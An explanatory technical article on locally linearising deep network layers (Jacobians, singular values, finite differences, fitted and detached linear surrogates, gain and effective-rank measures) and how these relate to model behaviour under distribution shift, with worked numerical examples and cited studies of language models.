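# Local linearisation and gain of deep network layers under distribution shift

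## What it means for a layer to amplify a change in its input

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers in sequence. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another. Nearly all layers are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes one of them for every input. Close to any one input, though, a matrix usually describes the layer well, and replacing the layer with that matrix is called local linearisation. The matrix determines the layer's gain, which is how strongly it enlarges a small change in its input, and its effective rank, which is roughly how many independent directions carry that effect. Researchers measure both because they may help explain why a network that does well on familiar data fails on unfamiliar data.

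### Layers as functions on vectors

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) describes a plain network as a chain of layers, in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vectors passed between layers are the network's activations, and the function from a layer's input activations to its output activations is the layer map. Training sets the weights and biases, and the layer map stays fixed afterwards.

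Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector for each. A layer consists mainly of attention, which mixes information between the tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward block, which works on each vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write this as h(next) = h + f(h), where h is the activation entering the layer and f(h) is the residual update. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta that they studied, h has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Many image networks also use residual updates.

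Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector before attention or the feed-forward block acts on it. RMSNorm, a widely used version, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries. This preserves the vector's direction but not its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13).

### Familiar inputs and shifted ones

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the data the model trained or adapted on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, uses "distribution shift" for any case in which the test distribution differs from the training distribution. One of its image tasks is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides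 in three hospitals, an ID test set of 33,560 more patches from the same slides, and an OOD test set of 85,054 patches from a different hospital. The task is the same in both tests, but another hospital may stain or scan its tissue differently, which would change the pixels.

In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data are harder to tell apart for language models, because outsiders cannot see the text a model was first trained on. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) got round this by training Llama 3.1 8B further on worked mathematics problems and counting MATH500, a mathematics test, as ID. They counted MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, as OOD. The model scored 87.5% on MATH500, 36.7% on MMLU and 83.7% on BoolQ. The tests differ in subject, format and difficulty, so these gaps do not measure the shift alone.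 For GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model, the paper's text names MMLU's mathematics questions as the ID test, but its results table lists them as OOD.

Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on what the model was trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that most image corruptions once used as standard OOD tests, such as blur and JPEG artefacts, no longer qualify because today's web-scraped training sets already contain them. A shift also doesn't always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because performance dropped on them, but they also describe shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including shifts across product categories and over time in sentiment analysis of product reviews.

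### The Jacobian and its singular values

Take a layer map f, an input x, and a small vector d to add to x. The vector d is a perturbation. It may be random noise, a change that an attacker has chosen, or a natural difference between two inputs. For small d,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d,

where J is the Jacobian of f at x. This is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i changes as input number j changes. It does the job for vectors that the slope does for a curve, and it is the best linear description of very small changes at that one point.

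The Jacobian of a plain layer is its weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the activation function at that unit's current value. Moon works through a network with one input and two units in its first layer, with weights 1.0 and −0.5. At the input 0.5 the slopes are about 0.74 and 0.48, so the Jacobian is the column (0.740, −0.238). Raising the input by 0.01 then raises the first unit by about 0.0074 and lowers the second by about 0.0024. The biases affect the Jacobian only by changing where the slopes are evaluated. Adding 100 to a layer's output makes the activation vector very long but does not change the layer's response to a perturbation, so activation size and sensitivity to change need separate measurements.

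A matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(3, 0.5) has singular values 3 and 0.5. It multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, so a perturbation of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.3 if it points along the first axis, 0.05 if it points along the second, and about 0.215 if it points halfway between them. The perturbations of length 0.1 form a circle, which the matrix turns into an ellipse with half-widths 0.3 and 0.05. The largest singular value, called the worst-case gain, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a perturbation.

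Every matrix behaves this way along the right axes. It sends some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own factor. The output directions may differ from the input ones because a matrix can also turn vectors, but singular values measure only the stretch.

The Jacobian of a layer with a residual update is I + K, where the identity matrix I carries the input through unchanged and K is the Jacobian of the update. Suppose K is diag(2, −0.5). The update alone doubles a change along the first axis, and it halves a change along the second and reverses its sign. Adding the identity gives diag(3, 0.5) again. So an update can amplify a change by reinforcing it or damp it by cancelling part of it, and adding 1 to the update's singular values does not generally give those of the whole layer.

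How small a perturbation must be for the first-order formula to hold has to be measured. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) tested this in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by perturbing the vector of a single token by different amounts and measuring the disturbance in the model's middle layers. If the formula holds, the disturbance should grow in proportion to the perturbation, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007. Below a certain size, the proportionality broke down because the model's 16-bit arithmetic could no longer represent the difference. The result covers only random perturbations in a narrow range of sizes, and an attacker's perturbation, or the difference between two hospitals' slides, can be far larger.

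### Why one set of weights has many Jacobians

In a layer with two ReLU units, the weight matrix diag(3, 0.5) and no biases, the Jacobian depends on the signs of the two inputs even though the weights are fixed. This is because a ReLU unit has slope 1 when its weighted input is positive and 0 when it is negative.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Jacobian | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
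| (1, 1) | on | on | diag(3, 0.5) | 3 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | diag(3, 0) | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | off | on | diag(0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | off | off | diag(0, 0) | 0 |

Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of (1, 1) changes the output from (3, 0.5) to (3.3, 0.5). The same change at (−1, 1) leaves the output unchanged. The linear approximation fails when a perturbation crosses a border between linear regions. At (−0.05, 1), the Jacobian predicts that the same change will have no effect, but the first coordinate rises to 0.05, the unit switches on, and the output moves by 0.15.

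A deep ReLU network has the same structure on a larger scale. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) label each unit 0 if it is off and 1 if it is on, and the string of labels identifies the region containing the input. Within a region, the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, and the matrix changes when the input crosses into another region.

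Transformers have no such clean regions. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, identifies activation functions, normalisation and softmax attention as the parts that make them nonlinear. In general, the Jacobian must be recomputed at every input. Jaca and colleagues derive its exact form part by part.

The feed-forward block in many current models makes two linear projections of its input, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the two together entry by entry. Each entry of the transformed projection therefore scales the matching entry of the other by an amount that varies continuously with the input.

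For each token, attention computes a weighted average of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, with weights calculated from the same tokens. A perturbation therefore affects the output in two ways, by changing the vectors being averaged and by changing the weights. Jaca and colleagues point out that when the weights are held fixed, averaging cannot amplify the perturbation, and only the fixed projection matrices around it can. This holds for each token's output separately, but the total disturbance over a sequence can still grow, because many later tokens may copy the one that changed. The effect through the weights disappears only if attention puts all its weight on one token. In their model the weights remained spread across tokens, with entropy between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

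For RMSNorm the Jacobian is (√D / ‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²), where D is the number of entries in x and ‖x‖ is its length. The second bracket removes any part of a perturbation that points along x, and the first factor scales the rest inversely with the length of x. When x is (3, 4), a perturbation of length 0.1 perpendicular to x changes the output by 0.028, and when x is (6, 8), it changes the output by 0.014. The gain at this step is therefore lower for an unfamiliar input with unusually long activations and higher for one with unusually short activations. The architecture alone doesn't determine whether a shift will raise or lower the gain of a whole layer.

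### Whether shift raises the gain, and whether the gain causes the errors

In the two-unit example, suppose that every training input had a negative first coordinate. The layer's largest singular value would be 0.5 on all of them, so it would look harmless. On a shifted input with a positive first coordinate, the same weights would produce a gain of 3. Sharma and colleagues propose that something similar happens inside language models, where a shift moves activations into directions that certain layers amplify, which makes the model's answers worse. They conclude that harmful behaviour depends on both the layer and its inputs, so it cannot be identified from the weights alone.

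That proposal contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that shifted inputs reach regions where layers amplify differences more. In 2018, Novak and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained classifiers of handwritten digits, which were much less sensitive to input changes near training images than away from them. But their networks were fully connected, a far simpler design than a transformer, and most of the points away from the data were not realistic images.

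The second claim is that the larger gain explains the errors. In the toy layer, this depends on what comes next, since the first unit's gain doesn't matter if a later layer ignores that unit. The same study shows that the link between sensitivity and error can be loose. The classifier got most of the test images with the very highest sensitivity wrong, but some other misclassified images had a sensitivity many orders of magnitude below that of the correctly classified ones.

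Amplification can also be necessary. Two images on either side of the line between "tumour" and "no tumour" may differ very little, and the classifier must enlarge that difference to give them different answers. Whether diag(3, 0.5) is a good layer depends on what the axes represent. If the first axis is the shape of the cell nuclei and the second is the colour of the stain, the layer triples a difference that matters for the diagnosis and halves one that doesn't. If the axes are swapped, the layer will do badly at a hospital where the stain colour is different.

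*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much trained networks magnify a tiny region of input space, which amounts to multiplying the singular values together. In a 34-layer residual network that classified small colour photographs with 92% accuracy, magnification was largest where the predicted class changed and smallest well inside a class. It was also high along boundaries that the network had misplaced. The paper leaves open whether magnification near boundaries generally helps on new data, and notes that a network could magnify too much and become too sensitive to small changes in its input.

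## Choosing a linear approximation of a layer

Several matrices can stand in for the same layer, and they can disagree about its gain. A function of one number shows how far apart they can be:

f(x) = x + 2 max(0, x − 3).

The function f(x) = x + 2 max(0, x − 3) has the form of a layer with a residual update. The input passes through, and the update adds 2 for every unit by which x exceeds 3. At x = 4 the output is 6, so the norm gain (output length divided by input length) is 1.5. The derivative there is 3, so moving x from 4 to 4.01 moves the output from 6 to 6.03. Only the derivative describes the response to a small perturbation.

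| Approximation | Slope in the example | What it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian at x = 4 | 3 | How does the output respond to a tiny change at this input? | Needs a new matrix for every input |
| Finite difference from x = 4 | 3 for any step up, 2 for a step down of 2 | How far does a change of this size and direction move the output? | Covers one direction at a time, and rounding spoils tiny steps |
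| Detached Jacobian at x = 4 | 1.5 | Which matrix turns this input into this output? | Does not describe the response to a change |
| Fit through the origin on x = 4 and 5 | 69/41 ≈ 1.68 | Which matrix best predicts outputs from inputs in this sample? | Mixes size with sensitivity |
| Fit with an intercept on x = 4 and 5 | 3 | Which matrix plus constant best predicts them? | Holds only for inputs like the sample |

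### The Jacobian at one input

Moon calls the chosen input an operating point, a control engineering term for the conditions under which a system is running. The method runs the network at that point, forms each layer's Jacobian from its weights and activation slopes, and multiplies the Jacobians in order. This gives two larger matrices. B holds the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to the input, and C holds the derivative of the output with respect to every hidden unit.

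The diagonal entries of BBᵀ are the units' squared sensitivities to the input. In Moon's small network with two hidden layers of two units, B is (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) at the input 0.5, and the squares are about 0.548, 0.057, 0.215 and 0.005. The input therefore moves the first unit of the first layer most and barely moves the last unit. The diagonal entries of CᵀC measure how strongly each unit affects the output. Moon combines the two matrices by taking the square roots of the eigenvalues of BBᵀCᵀC, which control engineers call Hankel singular values.

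By these definitions, the nonzero Hankel singular values equal the singular values of CB, which is the Jacobian of the whole network. The method therefore shows which units contribute most to the gain, but it doesn't provide a new measure of gain. Moon also found that the largest Hankel singular value shrinks when the operating point moves to where the activation functions flatten out, and that different units then dominate. The networks had only four and six hidden units, so these results illustrate the method but are not evidence about large models.

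The memory needed to store exact Jacobians grows quickly with layer size. Fernando and Guitchounts computed them on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text for Llama 3.1 8B and two other language models. In Llama, one layer's Jacobian has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes about 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing one for each of 32 layers and 1,000 samples would take about 2 terabytes.

Those figures cover one token's vector. Attention makes a token's output depend on the tokens before it, and each of those adds another matrix of the same size. Golden, who linearises whole language models, computes a separate matrix for every input token. Anyone reporting a gain for a transformer layer has to specify which token's input and which token's output the Jacobian connects, because a perturbation can have little effect on its own token's output and a large effect on those of later tokens.

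### Finite differences and the range where linearity holds

A finite difference estimates a layer's gain without derivatives. We run the layer on x and on x + εv, where v is a direction of length 1 and ε is the step size, and divide the length of the output change by ε. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches ‖Jv‖, the gain along v, where J is the layer's Jacobian at x. The ratio is also meaningful for large steps, where the Jacobian may approximate the layer poorly.

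In the example, the ratio of output change to input change is 3 for any upward step from x = 4. It is also 3 for a downward step that doesn't pass the kink at x = 3. A downward step of 2 ends at x = 2, where the output is 2, so the output falls by 4 and the ratio is 2. For a downward step of 3, the ratio is 5/3. The linear range from x = 4 is therefore unlimited upward and one unit wide downward.

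Rounding error limits how small the step ε can usefully be. If rounding changes the output by about η, it changes the ratio by about η/ε, which grows as the step shrinks. Curvature adds an error of about cε/2, where c is the rate at which the slope changes along v, and this grows with the step. The sum of the two errors is smallest at ε = √(2η/c). With η = 0.0001, rounding changes the measured gain by about 0.001 at a step of 0.1 and by about a million at a step of 10⁻¹⁰.

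In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) perturbed the token embeddings entering the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tracked the effect on the model's final hidden state. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to the embeddings had a largest singular value of 615.3 and a smallest of about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

With a perturbation of size 0.1, directions with large singular values produced larger disturbances than directions with small ones, as the Jacobian predicts. At 10⁻¹⁰, this difference largely disappeared. Perturbations along singular directions from across the whole range, along single coordinates and along a random direction all grew similarly and reached very large gains in the later layers.

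This happens because a step of 10⁻¹⁰ is close to the size at which the output first changes at all. In a separate measurement, Islam and colleagues searched for the largest step that left the model's output bit-for-bit unchanged. It averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and varied only about threefold across all 4,096 singular directions. Below that size the measured gain is zero, and just above it the gain is a small rounding jump divided by the extremely small step size.

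The same pattern appeared in sweeps of tiny steps over 100 prompts from each of two datasets. The median gain between neighbouring steps was exactly zero, while the mean was 3.8 million on one dataset and 8.8 million on the other. The output hardly changed over a sweep, by at most about 0.0001 and 0.015 respectively. These large gains are correct ratios, but they result from the arithmetic rather than the layer map.

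Islam and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity of a program running in finite precision is governed by the size of the perturbation, not by the Jacobian's singular values. They do not extend this claim to the mathematical derivative, and their measurements support the distinction. A single estimate along the leading direction gave a gain above 900, which is impossible for a linear map whose largest singular value is 615.3. They then added random noise of size 10⁻⁹ to the inputs, averaged the outputs over repeated runs, and took the difference between the averages. The estimate fell to about 600 with ten runs and stayed there with 100 or more. Averaging removes most of the rounding error because the error varies from run to run while the layer's true response stays the same.

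The perturbation size below which rounding makes results unreliable depends on the number format. It was larger in 16-bit arithmetic and much smaller in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding can also change the model's next token, but mainly when two candidates are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tested perturbations up to 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. About 16% of neighbouring points on their grid had different most likely next tokens.

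The usable range for a layer can be found by fixing x and v, starting with a step about a millionth of the length of x, and multiplying the step by about three each time. When the step is large enough to avoid rounding error but too small for curvature to matter, the ratio of output change to step size should stay constant, as Jaca and colleagues found over a narrow range in their smaller model. This constant should match ‖Jv‖ from automatic differentiation, and v and −v should give the same result. In the example, they agree for steps up to 1 and disagree after that.

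The sweep needs to be repeated on both ID and OOD inputs, because the linear range depends on x. A fixed step size may be inside the linear range for ID inputs but outside it for OOD inputs, and the measured gains would then differ partly because of the step size. The size of the step relative to the activation also matters, since a perturbation of length 0.1 is 10% of the length of an activation of length 1 but only 0.1% of one of length 100. If the curve has no flat region, the layer has no single gain at the step sizes tested, and the whole curve should be reported.

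### Freezing the parts that depend on the input

Multiplying the Jacobian by the input doesn't usually give the layer's output. In the example, the product is 3 × 4 = 12, but the output is 6. Golden looked for a matrix that reproduces the output, so that ordinary linear algebra could describe how a language model arrived at a prediction.

In a ReLU network without biases, the derivative times the input equals the output, because the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix within each linear region. Many open language models also have no biases, but they multiply input-dependent quantities together, so this equality can fail. For example, g(x) = x · x has output 9 and derivative 6 at x = 3, so the derivative times the input is 18. If one of the two factors is held fixed at 3, the function becomes 3x, and its slope times the input is 9, which matches the output.

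Golden holds three parts of a transformer fixed at their current values when computing the derivative: the divisor in each normalisation step, the nonlinear factor in the feed-forward block, and the attention weights. The linear factor that the nonlinear factor multiplies can still vary, as can the vectors that attention averages. The software instruction for treating a value as a constant during differentiation is "detach", hence the name detached Jacobian. Detaching changes only the derivative calculation, not the model's output.

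On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden compared the detached result with the model's output for several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The relative error was around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. The small errors are strong evidence that the method was implemented correctly, but the method guarantees the match by construction, apart from rounding, so the comparison does not test how the model responds to change.

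Freezing RMSNorm's divisor at the input (3, 4) gives 0.283 times the identity matrix, which reproduces the output exactly. However, this matrix also predicts that lengthening the input by 0.1 will lengthen the output by 0.028. RMSNorm ignores the input's length, so the output doesn't change, and the true Jacobian correctly gives zero.

The detached matrix, like any matrix that maps x to f(x), also has a largest singular value of at least the norm gain ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖. If a distribution shift makes a layer's outputs longer relative to its inputs, this lower bound rises even if the layer has become less sensitive. In one dimension the largest singular value equals the norm gain. For positive x the example function equals [1 + 2 max(0, 1 − 3/x)] · x, and freezing the bracket at x = 4 gives 1.5. Golden's procedure would need the function rewritten in a form like this, because the constant 3 acts as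 a bias.

Golden acknowledges that the match holds only at the exact input, and that a short distance away the detached matrix will be extremely different. He considers this less important for language models because their inputs are discrete tokens, so the model never receives an embedding slightly different from a real one. That is reasonable for explaining one prediction, but it doesn't help with gain inside the network, where activations take continuous values and a change of wording can move them by any amount.

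Golden found that the matrices carry some information over to other inputs. He took the matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and blended its output into the activations for a new prompt about visiting Arizona. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote about a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. The matrix evidently contained the concept, but a few such examples don't show that it predicts activations for other prompts. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore class Golden's matrices as approximate linearisations, while Golden describes them as nearly exact. The matrices reproduce the output almost exactly at the original input, but they don't exactly predict how it changes when the input changes.

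### Fitting a matrix to recorded activations

A fitted surrogate requires no derivatives, only recorded pairs of input and output activations. Least squares chooses the matrix W that minimises the sum of ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² over the sample, where xᵢ is a layer's input and yᵢ its output. The solution is

W = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

In the example, the outputs at x = 4 and 5 are 6 and 9, so the least-squares line through the origin has slope (24 + 45)/(16 + 25) = 69/41. It misses both points, predicting about 6.73 and 8.41. Its slope is close to the average output divided by the average input, 7.5/4.5 ≈ 1.67, so it mostly reflects the size of the outputs relative to the inputs. With an intercept, the line can be 3x − 6, which fits both points exactly and has the correct slope.

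Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, give the solution with an intercept. In the notation used here, it is

W = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹, with intercept mean(y) − W mean(x).

Covariances measure variation around the mean, so the matrix no longer has to account for the average activation, as it must in the formula without an intercept.

Leaving out the intercept can make a layer appear to amplify perturbations when it doesn't. Suppose a layer adds the same vector b to every input. Its Jacobian is the identity, so it passes every perturbation through unchanged. The fit without an intercept gives W = I + b mᵀM⁻¹, where m is the mean input and M is the average of xxᵀ. The extra term has rank one, whatever the layer's dimension. If the inputs have mean (10, 0) and unit variance in each coordinate, and b is (20, 0), then W is about diag(2.98, 1). Subtracting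 the identity leaves diag(1.98, 0), which looks like strong amplification along one direction. With an intercept, W is the identity. Sharma and colleagues fitted their surrogates of Llama layers without an intercept, so those surrogates could show the same false amplification.

A good linear fit can be useful even when the layer is not linear. Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden layer to classify handwritten digits and derived its best linear approximation directly from the weights, assuming that each digit's images follow a Gaussian distribution. They then removed the approximation's leading input directions from every test image. Removing four directions cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to guessing, although people could still read the digits. The original network therefore depended on these directions, including on images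 unlike its training data. This is a favourable case, however, because digit images closely resemble a mixture of Gaussians.

### When a fit equals the average Jacobian

A fitted surrogate and the Jacobian come from different calculations, but under one condition the fit equals the Jacobian averaged over the inputs. The condition is that the inputs are Gaussian, and the result follows from Stein's lemma. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) states the lemma for a vector x of independent standard normal entries and a function g with one output:

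E[g(x) x] = E[∇g(x)],

where E is the average over x and ∇g is the vector of g's partial derivatives.

In one dimension, the proof uses integration by parts. The standard normal density p satisfies p′(x) = −x p(x), so the average of g(x)x is the integral of −g(x)p′(x). Moving the derivative from p to g turns this into the integral of g′(x)p(x), which is the average slope of g.

Now let the inputs have mean m and covariance Σ, and write x = m + Σ^(1/2) z, where z is standard normal. As a function of z, the layer has Jacobian J Σ^(1/2). Applying the lemma to each output gives E[f zᵀ] = E[J] Σ^(1/2), and multiplying on the right by Σ^(1/2) gives Cov(f, x) = E[J] Σ. The fit with an intercept has slope Cov(f, x) Σ⁻¹, which equals E[J], the average Jacobian. Without an intercept, the result holds only if the mean input is zero or the fitted intercept would have been zero.

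In the example, the average derivative equals the fitted slope. If x is normal with mean 3 and variance 1, half the inputs have derivative 1 and half have derivative 3, so the average derivative is 2. With z = x − 3, the fitted slope is 1 + 2 E[z²; z > 0], where the expectation is over all inputs and counts z² as zero when z ≤ 0. This expectation is ½, so the fitted slope is also 2.

When inputs are clustered, the slope of the fitted line can differ from the average derivative over the inputs. Suppose nine inputs sit at x = 2 and one at x = 10, with outputs 2 and 24 and derivatives 1 and 3. The average derivative over the inputs is 1.2, but the fitted line has slope 22/8 = 2.75. The function doesn't have this slope at any point. The fitted slope is the average derivative over the interval from 2 to 10, most of which contains no data. The line passes through every data point, so the fitting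 error is zero and doesn't reveal the discrepancy.

Mixtures of Gaussians show where the discrepancy comes from. Belrose and Rigg extend their formulas to mixtures by splitting the covariance into a within-cluster part and a part between cluster means. Stein's lemma relates the within-cluster part to the average Jacobian in each cluster. The between-cluster part reflects how the layer's average output changes from one cluster to the next, which can be far from any local slope. In the example with nine inputs and one outlier, the whole slope comes from the between-cluster part.

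The Jacobian lens, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, translates a model's activations into words using the Jacobian between a middle layer and a later one, averaged over many texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects to an attempt to explain the lens as an approximate least-squares fit, because real transformer activations are not Gaussian. They have heavy-tailed features, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also distinguishes the lens, which is computed from the model's own derivatives, from the earlier "tuned lens", which is fitted.

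Stein's lemma has a more general version for non-Gaussian distributions, which replaces x on the left-hand side with the score, the negative gradient of the log input density. For a standard normal, the score is x, so this version reduces to the ordinary lemma. Using the general version would require knowing the density of activations in thousands of dimensions, so averaging computed Jacobians is usually more practical.

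Even the correct average may not resemble any individual Jacobian. If a layer has slope 3 on half its inputs and −3 on the other half, it amplifies every perturbation threefold, yet its average slope is zero. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual and average Jacobians in four open language models and found that their singular values could differ markedly. They show that the average Jacobian's largest singular value depends both on how strongly perturbations grow and on whether the response points in the same direction across texts and token positions. This value can never exceed the average of the individual largest singular values. An average Jacobian therefore describes the response the inputs share, while averaging the singular values computed at each input gives a better measure of typical gain.

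Fernando and Guitchounts use both the average Jacobian and Jacobians computed separately for each sample. They report that about 98% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues come in complex pairs, a sign of rotation. Their condition numbers, which divide the largest singular value by the smallest, are medians over the per-sample Jacobians.

### Checking a fitted matrix

The basic test of a linear approximation is how well it predicts the layer's outputs on activations not used in the fit. Belrose and Rigg report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs. For their digit classifier, the linear approximation's error rose sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until around 4,000. A quadratic approximation still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training. A linear approximation can therefore fit a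 layer well at one stage of training and poorly at a later one.

For a layer with a residual update, the error should be measured as a fraction of the update's variance, not the whole output's. If the update supplies 1% of the output's variance, the identity matrix explains 99% of the output's variance but contains no information about what the layer does. Variance can also be a poor guide to importance, because a small error in a direction that later layers rely on may matter more than a large error in another direction. Belrose and Rigg found that the unexplained variance fell in the first few hundred training steps, but this fall disappeared when they instead measured the difference between the approximation's predicted probabilities and the network's.

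The sample must also contain enough independent vectors. A fit in 4,096 dimensions needs at least 4,096 linearly independent inputs to determine W, or 4,097 in general position if it includes an intercept, and considerably more to estimate W well. Tokens from the same text tend to have similar activations, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples. With too few vectors, many matrices fit equally well, and standard software usually returns the one with the smallest norm, which maps every direction orthogonal to the sampled inputs to zero.

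Using the minimum-norm least-squares fit W can badly distort the estimated update W − I. Suppose a layer leaves its two-dimensional input unchanged, and all the sampled inputs lie along the first axis. The fitted W is diag(1, 0), so W − I is diag(0, −1), which wrongly implies that the layer erases the second axis. With 1,000 linearly independent inputs in 4,096 dimensions, the same error would give the update 3,096 spurious singular values of 1 and could make its effective rank look very high. Fitting the update y − x directly avoids this error because unsampled directions then receive an update of zero, but it still doesn't show what the layer does there.

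Least squares also weights each input by its squared length, so a vector 100 times longer than the others counts 10,000 times as much as each of them in Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Adding one input at x = 100 to the sample of 4 and 5 raises the slope of the fit through the origin from 1.68 to about 2.93. It therefore helps to refit without the longest few vectors, and to fit separately any token position with unusually large activations, such as the start of a text. If the leading singular values change greatly, the original ones reflected those few vectors and not the layer's usual behaviour.

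## Calculating gain and effective rank

The Jacobian of a layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs and outputs has 4,096 singular values at each input. Researchers summarise these values as a gain and an effective rank. Each has several formulas, and two formulas for effective rank can give results that differ by a factor of several hundred on the same matrix.

### Gain

Let J be the matrix that approximates the layer, n the number of entries in its input, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … its singular values. The running example is J = diag(10, 1, 1, 1).

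The worst-case gain is σ₁, here 10. An attacker who can choose any small perturbation of a given length can move the output by at most about σ₁ times that length. The layer's Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on output change divided by input change over a stated set of inputs. The worst-case gain at one input is only a lower bound on that constant, because another input may have a higher gain (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023, *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*).

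The average gain is ‖J‖_F/√n. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the square root of Σσ². In the example the average gain is √103/2 ≈ 5.07. It describes random noise, since it is the root-mean-square enlargement of a random direction v of length 1. The proof takes two lines:

E[vvᵀ] = I/n, because all axes are alike and the squared entries of v sum to 1;

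E‖Jv‖² = tr(J E[vvᵀ] Jᵀ) = tr(JJᵀ)/n = ‖J‖_F²/n.

In high dimensions, the worst-case and average gains can differ greatly. A 4,096-dimensional matrix that multiplies one direction by 10 and maps all orthogonal directions to zero has a worst-case gain of 10 but an average gain of 10/√4096 ≈ 0.16. This layer would greatly shrink random noise but amplify a perturbation along the remaining direction tenfold.

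For a specific natural change, such as the difference between the activations of a sentence and its paraphrase, the relevant gain is ‖Jv‖, where v is the difference scaled to length 1, because natural changes are neither random nor chosen by an attacker. For a family of changes with mean zero and covariance Σ, the root-mean-square gain is √(tr(JΣJᵀ)/tr Σ). In the running example, changes confined to the last three coordinates have a gain of 1, although the average gain is 5.07. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) also uses JΣJᵀ, to describe the spread that small random alterations of an image cause in an encoder's output.

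Norm gain, ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖, is the factor by which the layer changes the activation's length. If the example layer has no bias, it leaves the input (0, 3, 4, 0) unchanged, so the norm gain is 1, even though the worst-case gain is 10.

Norm gain is still useful for judging the size of a perturbation relative to the activation. Dividing the gain along the perturbation's direction by the norm gain shows whether the perturbation grew relative to the activation. If a layer doubles the norms of both, the perturbation's relative size is unchanged.

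### Effective rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is nearly useless here because even slight random noise almost surely gives a matrix full rank (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022, *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*). Effective rank instead measures how many singular values matter, and the result depends on how the formula weights the small ones.

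| Measure | Formula | Value for (10, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1.03 |
| Participation ratio, squared values | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.06 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = σ²/Σσ² | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio, raw values | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 1.64 |
| Entropy rank, raw values | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = σ/Σσ | 2.21 |
| Count above an absolute threshold of 0.5 | number of σ > 0.5 | 4 |
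| Count above a fifth of the largest | number of σ > 0.2σ₁ | 1 |
| Directions that supply 95% of Σσ² | smallest sufficient number | 1 |

The first five formulas all give r for a matrix with r equal singular values and zeros elsewhere, but their results differ when the nonzero values are unequal. When computed from squared singular values, the stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the entropy rank. The participation ratio and the entropy rank are larger when computed from raw singular values, because squaring gives the large values more weight.

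The stable rank also relates the two main gains: the average gain equals σ₁√(stable rank/n). In the example this is 10 × √(1.03/4) ≈ 5.07. None of the first five measures depends on the scale of the matrix. The singular values (0.1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give the same five results as (10, 1, 1, 1), so a low effective rank by itself doesn't mean that a layer amplifies anything.

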